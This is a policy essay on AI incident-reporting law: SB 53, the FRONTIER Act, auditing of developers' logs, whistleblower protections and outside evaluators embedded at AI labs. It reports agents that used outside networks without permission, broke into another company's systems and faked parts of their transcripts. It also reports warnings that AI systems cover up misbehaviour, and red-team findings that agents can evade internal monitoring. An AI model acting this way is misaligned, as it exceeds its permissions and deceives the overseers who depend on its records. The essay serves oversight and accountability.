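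An independent decision-maker removes the conflict of interest, at least in principle. Congress did this for "urgent concern" complaints when it gave the inspector general sole authority over them, though a new inspector general can still take a narrower view. The FRONTIER Act would add an outside check, but the developer would still decide whether an event was a critical safety incident. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would make each very large developer retain a licensed outside assessor, with access to unredacted records at any time. "Very large" means revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years. An assessor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce.

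If the regulator decides which incidents are reportable, developers still have to judge which events are candidates and notify it of those. A developer that must give notice of every "possible loss of control" can read "possible" narrowly. The arrangement works only if the law lists candidate events that staff can recognise without a legal opinion, such as an agent using an outside network without permission. The regulator can then take three weeks to classify an event, because it already has the facts and a contact at the developer.

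All of these arrangements fail if the person who sees the event does not pass it on. At OpenAI, one team's observations in May did not help the leaders who handled the July outage. Whoever decides whether an incident is reportable needs the company to require staff to send such observations to one place.

### Checks that expose a narrow reading

The least burdensome check is a regular statement that nothing reportable occurred, which California now requires from companies testing self-driving cars. It makes deliberate concealment riskier but does much less to stop companies from interpreting the reporting rules narrowly. An AI developer that defines loss of control as being unable to switch a model off can honestly declare that no loss of control occurred that year. The statement should therefore include the definition the developer used and the number of events it considered but judged not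 reportable.

An auditor can then check the events that a developer logged but did not report. Suppose a developer logs 200 events in a year and reports none of them, but should have reported ten. An auditor who reads 40 randomly chosen entries has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the developer should have reported only one event, the chance of finding it falls to 20%. The auditor should therefore read every entry about an event that reached another company's systems or involved model weights, and sample the rest.

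An auditor who checks only the log can't find incidents that nobody logged, so the auditor also needs some of the raw material, such as security alerts and agents' transcripts. Even these may mislead, since some of the OpenAI agents faked parts of their transcripts. An auditor should therefore be wary of relying on a transcript written by the model under investigation. In October 2026 METR, whose staff had helped investigate the OpenAI agents, warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It wants companies to treat the tools that record what their models do as critical to security.

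Victims such as Hugging Face are useful reporters because they have no reason to hide an incident for the developer. SB 53 doesn't require the Office of Emergency Services to read their reports. A better rule would make the developer respond to a credible outside report within, say, ten days, by filing its own report or explaining why it hasn't. Victims will still fail to notice many incidents, as most did in Anthropic's incidents, and those who do notice an attack often can't tell whose model carried it out.

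Published counts are a weaker check. If one developer records 300 rejected events in a year and a similar developer records four, the low number could mean safer models, worse monitoring or a stricter standard for what to record. An auditor can still use the difference to decide which developer to examine first.

### Whom SB 53 protects when they speak up

An employee can reveal an event that the company never wrote down. SB 53 protects employees in two ways, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains in detail.

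Any employee may report a violation of the law, including a violation of SB 53. An engineer who has reasonable cause to believe that the company missed the 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident can tell a government agency, and the company may not retaliate, even if the engineer turns out to be wrong. The same protection covers reports that a large developer broke its own safety framework or misled the public about catastrophic risk.

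A smaller group, called "covered employees", may report a danger that breaks no law. They are the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, so the act's thresholds of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage apply here too. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the wording suggests a danger of 49 deaths isn't enough, whereas New York protects employees who warn of significant harm to one person.

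It is also unclear who belongs to the group. Read broadly, it includes anyone with some responsibility for information security, because SB 53's whistleblower definition covers theft of model weights that causes a loss of property. It could also be limited to the few people on a safety team who work on catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025) attributes the limited eligibility to late amendments to the bill in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

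Suppose an OpenAI engineer had seen the agents on the internet in late May and told the attorney general. Nobody had been injured, so the company probably didn't have to report the incident and hadn't violated the reporting rule. To be protected, the engineer would have needed a reasonable belief that some other law had been broken, perhaps because the agents seemed to have deceived the company, or would have had to be a covered employee reporting a danger of mass casualties or enormous losses. Such a danger would be hard to infer from an agent browsing the web. The narrow definition of an incident would therefore also have narrowed the protection for anyone who wanted to report one in May. By mid-July the engineer would have had a stronger case, because breaking into another company's computers may violate other laws.

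Neither kind of protection covers outside evaluators or contractors, although AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. The law protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to act. It does not protect disclosures to the press, even in an emergency. It also doesn't list the Office of Emergency Services as a recipient for these warnings, although the Office receives the companies' own incident reports.

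Large developers must run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee every month and its board every quarter, which makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a complaint. But the act doesn't expressly prohibit the company from trying to identify who complained, which may be easy when few employees are covered. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and a court order, and the company bears much of the burden of proof. The state can fine the company at most $10,000 per violation, which is a very small amount for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

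### Outsiders inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators would, among other things, check that the company keeps its safety commitments and "report incidents", according to a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Amodei compared them to the supervisors banking regulators place inside banks.

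A team from METR began receiving this access soon afterwards, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October. The team's six members have company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

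METR's first large report from its work at Anthropic shows how much a power to redact can matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings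 depended on the redacted material.

That right matters because readers know that something was removed and roughly where. They still have to take METR's word for what it was. Redactions have not always been so heavy. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions.

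OpenAI has also given outside researchers access. In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. These matter for incident reporting because an agent that evades the monitoring never appears in any log. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI models, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

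Gyges thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at will, and some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, as METR acknowledges. METR also works from a research centre that hosts staff from some of those companies, and an accountant with such ties would often have to decline the audit.

The published record is somewhat more favorable to METR. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk from automating research, and found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support that conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on other evidence. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR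 again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

In that case, an outsider who had seen private evidence publicly disputed a determination. Nothing comparable has happened with an incident under SB 53. But Gyges's point about authority still applies. METR could disagree because Anthropic let it, and an assessor who expects to lose access over a harsh finding has a reason to soften its findings. A statute could guarantee access, as the FRONTIER Act would. Under that bill the developer would still hire the assessor, so Congress's auditor would have to report every year on whether assessors were independent of the industry.

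Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. She would rather see the evidence in public than rely on an expert's private judgement. This is a strong objection to letting an assessor certify that a model is safe, but a weaker one to letting an assessor decide whether an agent used somebody else's server without permission, which is mostly a question of fact.

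Legislators can also separate publication from reporting. A company may have good reasons to keep its training methods out of a public document, and delaying that document by some weeks may be harmless. Neither point justifies withholding an incident from a government office that handles secrets. An assessor should be free to send that office an unredacted account the same day, and the law should protect assessors who do.

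### When the regulator narrows the duty

Giving the decision to a public body removes the company's incentive to stay silent, but public bodies narrow duties as well. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, is a recent American example. It required most small companies to tell the Treasury's FinCEN bureau who really owned them. In March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the duty against American companies, and later that month FinCEN redefined "reporting company" to mean only a company formed abroad. This removed nearly all of the more than 32 million companies that FinCEN had expected to report. The Treasury could make the change without a vote in Congress because Congress had let it exempt further classes of company.

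An agency can achieve much of this with less effort by issuing guidance that adopts the industry's reading, or by telling a developer informally that an event does not count. California's Office of Emergency Services came close to doing this when it told legislators that the OpenAI intrusion did not meet the threshold. It published no analysis of the deception category, and other developers have presumably noted its answer.

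Lack of staff can narrow a reporting duty even when officials don't want to narrow it. The Office mainly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Office has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger when no law has been broken. The state may also not know which companies must report. In January 2026, the Institute could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and could identify only OpenAI as a large one. The FRONTIER Act's public registry would help the state identify the companies that must report.

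Hiring experts helps, but there are few to hire. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53, now works at the Office. Another of the report's writers has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Regulatory staff in this field will often negotiate with former colleagues, and some may hope to work for the companies later.

SB 53 exempts its reports from the public records law, so if the Office accepted a poor excuse from a developer, outsiders would probably never see it.

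### Fixed text or rulemaking power

A legislature can fix the definition in statute or let an agency revise it. SB 53 fixes its definition of an incident in statute, so only a new statute can close the gap that the July intrusions exposed. Agencies can be quicker and more careful, as the health department was with its 2013 breach test and California's motor vehicle regulator was with its new definition of a test car.

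The same power shrank the duty to report who owns a company and raised the threshold for a "major incident". It may also be lopsided, because companies that must file more reports can sue when an agency widens a definition, but hardly anyone has an injury that would let them sue when it narrows one. *Loper Bright* changes little where Congress has expressly told an agency to define a term. The order of February 2025 also requires federal agencies to follow the president's legal opinions, so an under secretary of commerce who read "loss of control" broadly could be told to stop.

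Opponents of such power also argue that elected legislators should decide what people are penalized for, since a missed report can bring a developer a penalty of up to $1 million. Companies need to know the rule before an incident happens, and a definition that changes every year makes that harder, especially for developers much smaller than OpenAI. These are fair objections to an open-ended power to define a "critical safety incident". They apply less to a power to add specific events to a list, after public notice and without retroactive effect.

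Ziosi and colleagues, in the Carnegie report, argue that a legislature that acts too early may entrench a bad rule, while one that waits may leave people exposed. Their answer is "trust but verify", an approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that California make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and that the state build up the organisations able to evaluate models. They say that how California sorts incoming incident information is one of the early choices that will shape its approach for years. The statute already relies on companies to report incidents, but it does not provide for most of the verification.

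The dilemma favours some rulemaking power, since nobody in 2025 had a list of everything an AI agent might do in 2026. Four limits would make the power harder to misuse:

- **A floor.** The agency may add events to the statutory list but may not remove any. If one kind of event produces too many reports, the agency can move it from urgent notices to a quarterly summary, so that the information still arrives. The FRONTIER Act has something closer to the reverse, because it lets the under secretary raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds and so release developers from its duties.
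- **Published interpretations.** When the agency tells a developer that an event is not reportable, it publishes the reasoning within 30 days, without the company's name or technical secrets. No developer may rely on an unpublished answer. OLC's secret opinion on the boat strikes shows what legislators are up against otherwise.
- **Reports to the legislature.** Each year the agency states how many notices it received, how many it classified as not reportable, how many it had not yet read, and how many staff it had to read them.
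- **Review dates.** Each interpretation lapses after two years unless the agency renews it with reasons. SB 53's annual reviews should also cover the definition of an incident, which they now omit.

Legislators will sometimes put a useless event on the statutory list of reportable incidents, and the agency will have to keep counting it until they amend the list. Reviewing the agency's interpretations by set dates takes staff time, and an administration hostile to reporting could deliberately let a broad interpretation lapse. The statutory list would still apply, which is the main reason to have one.
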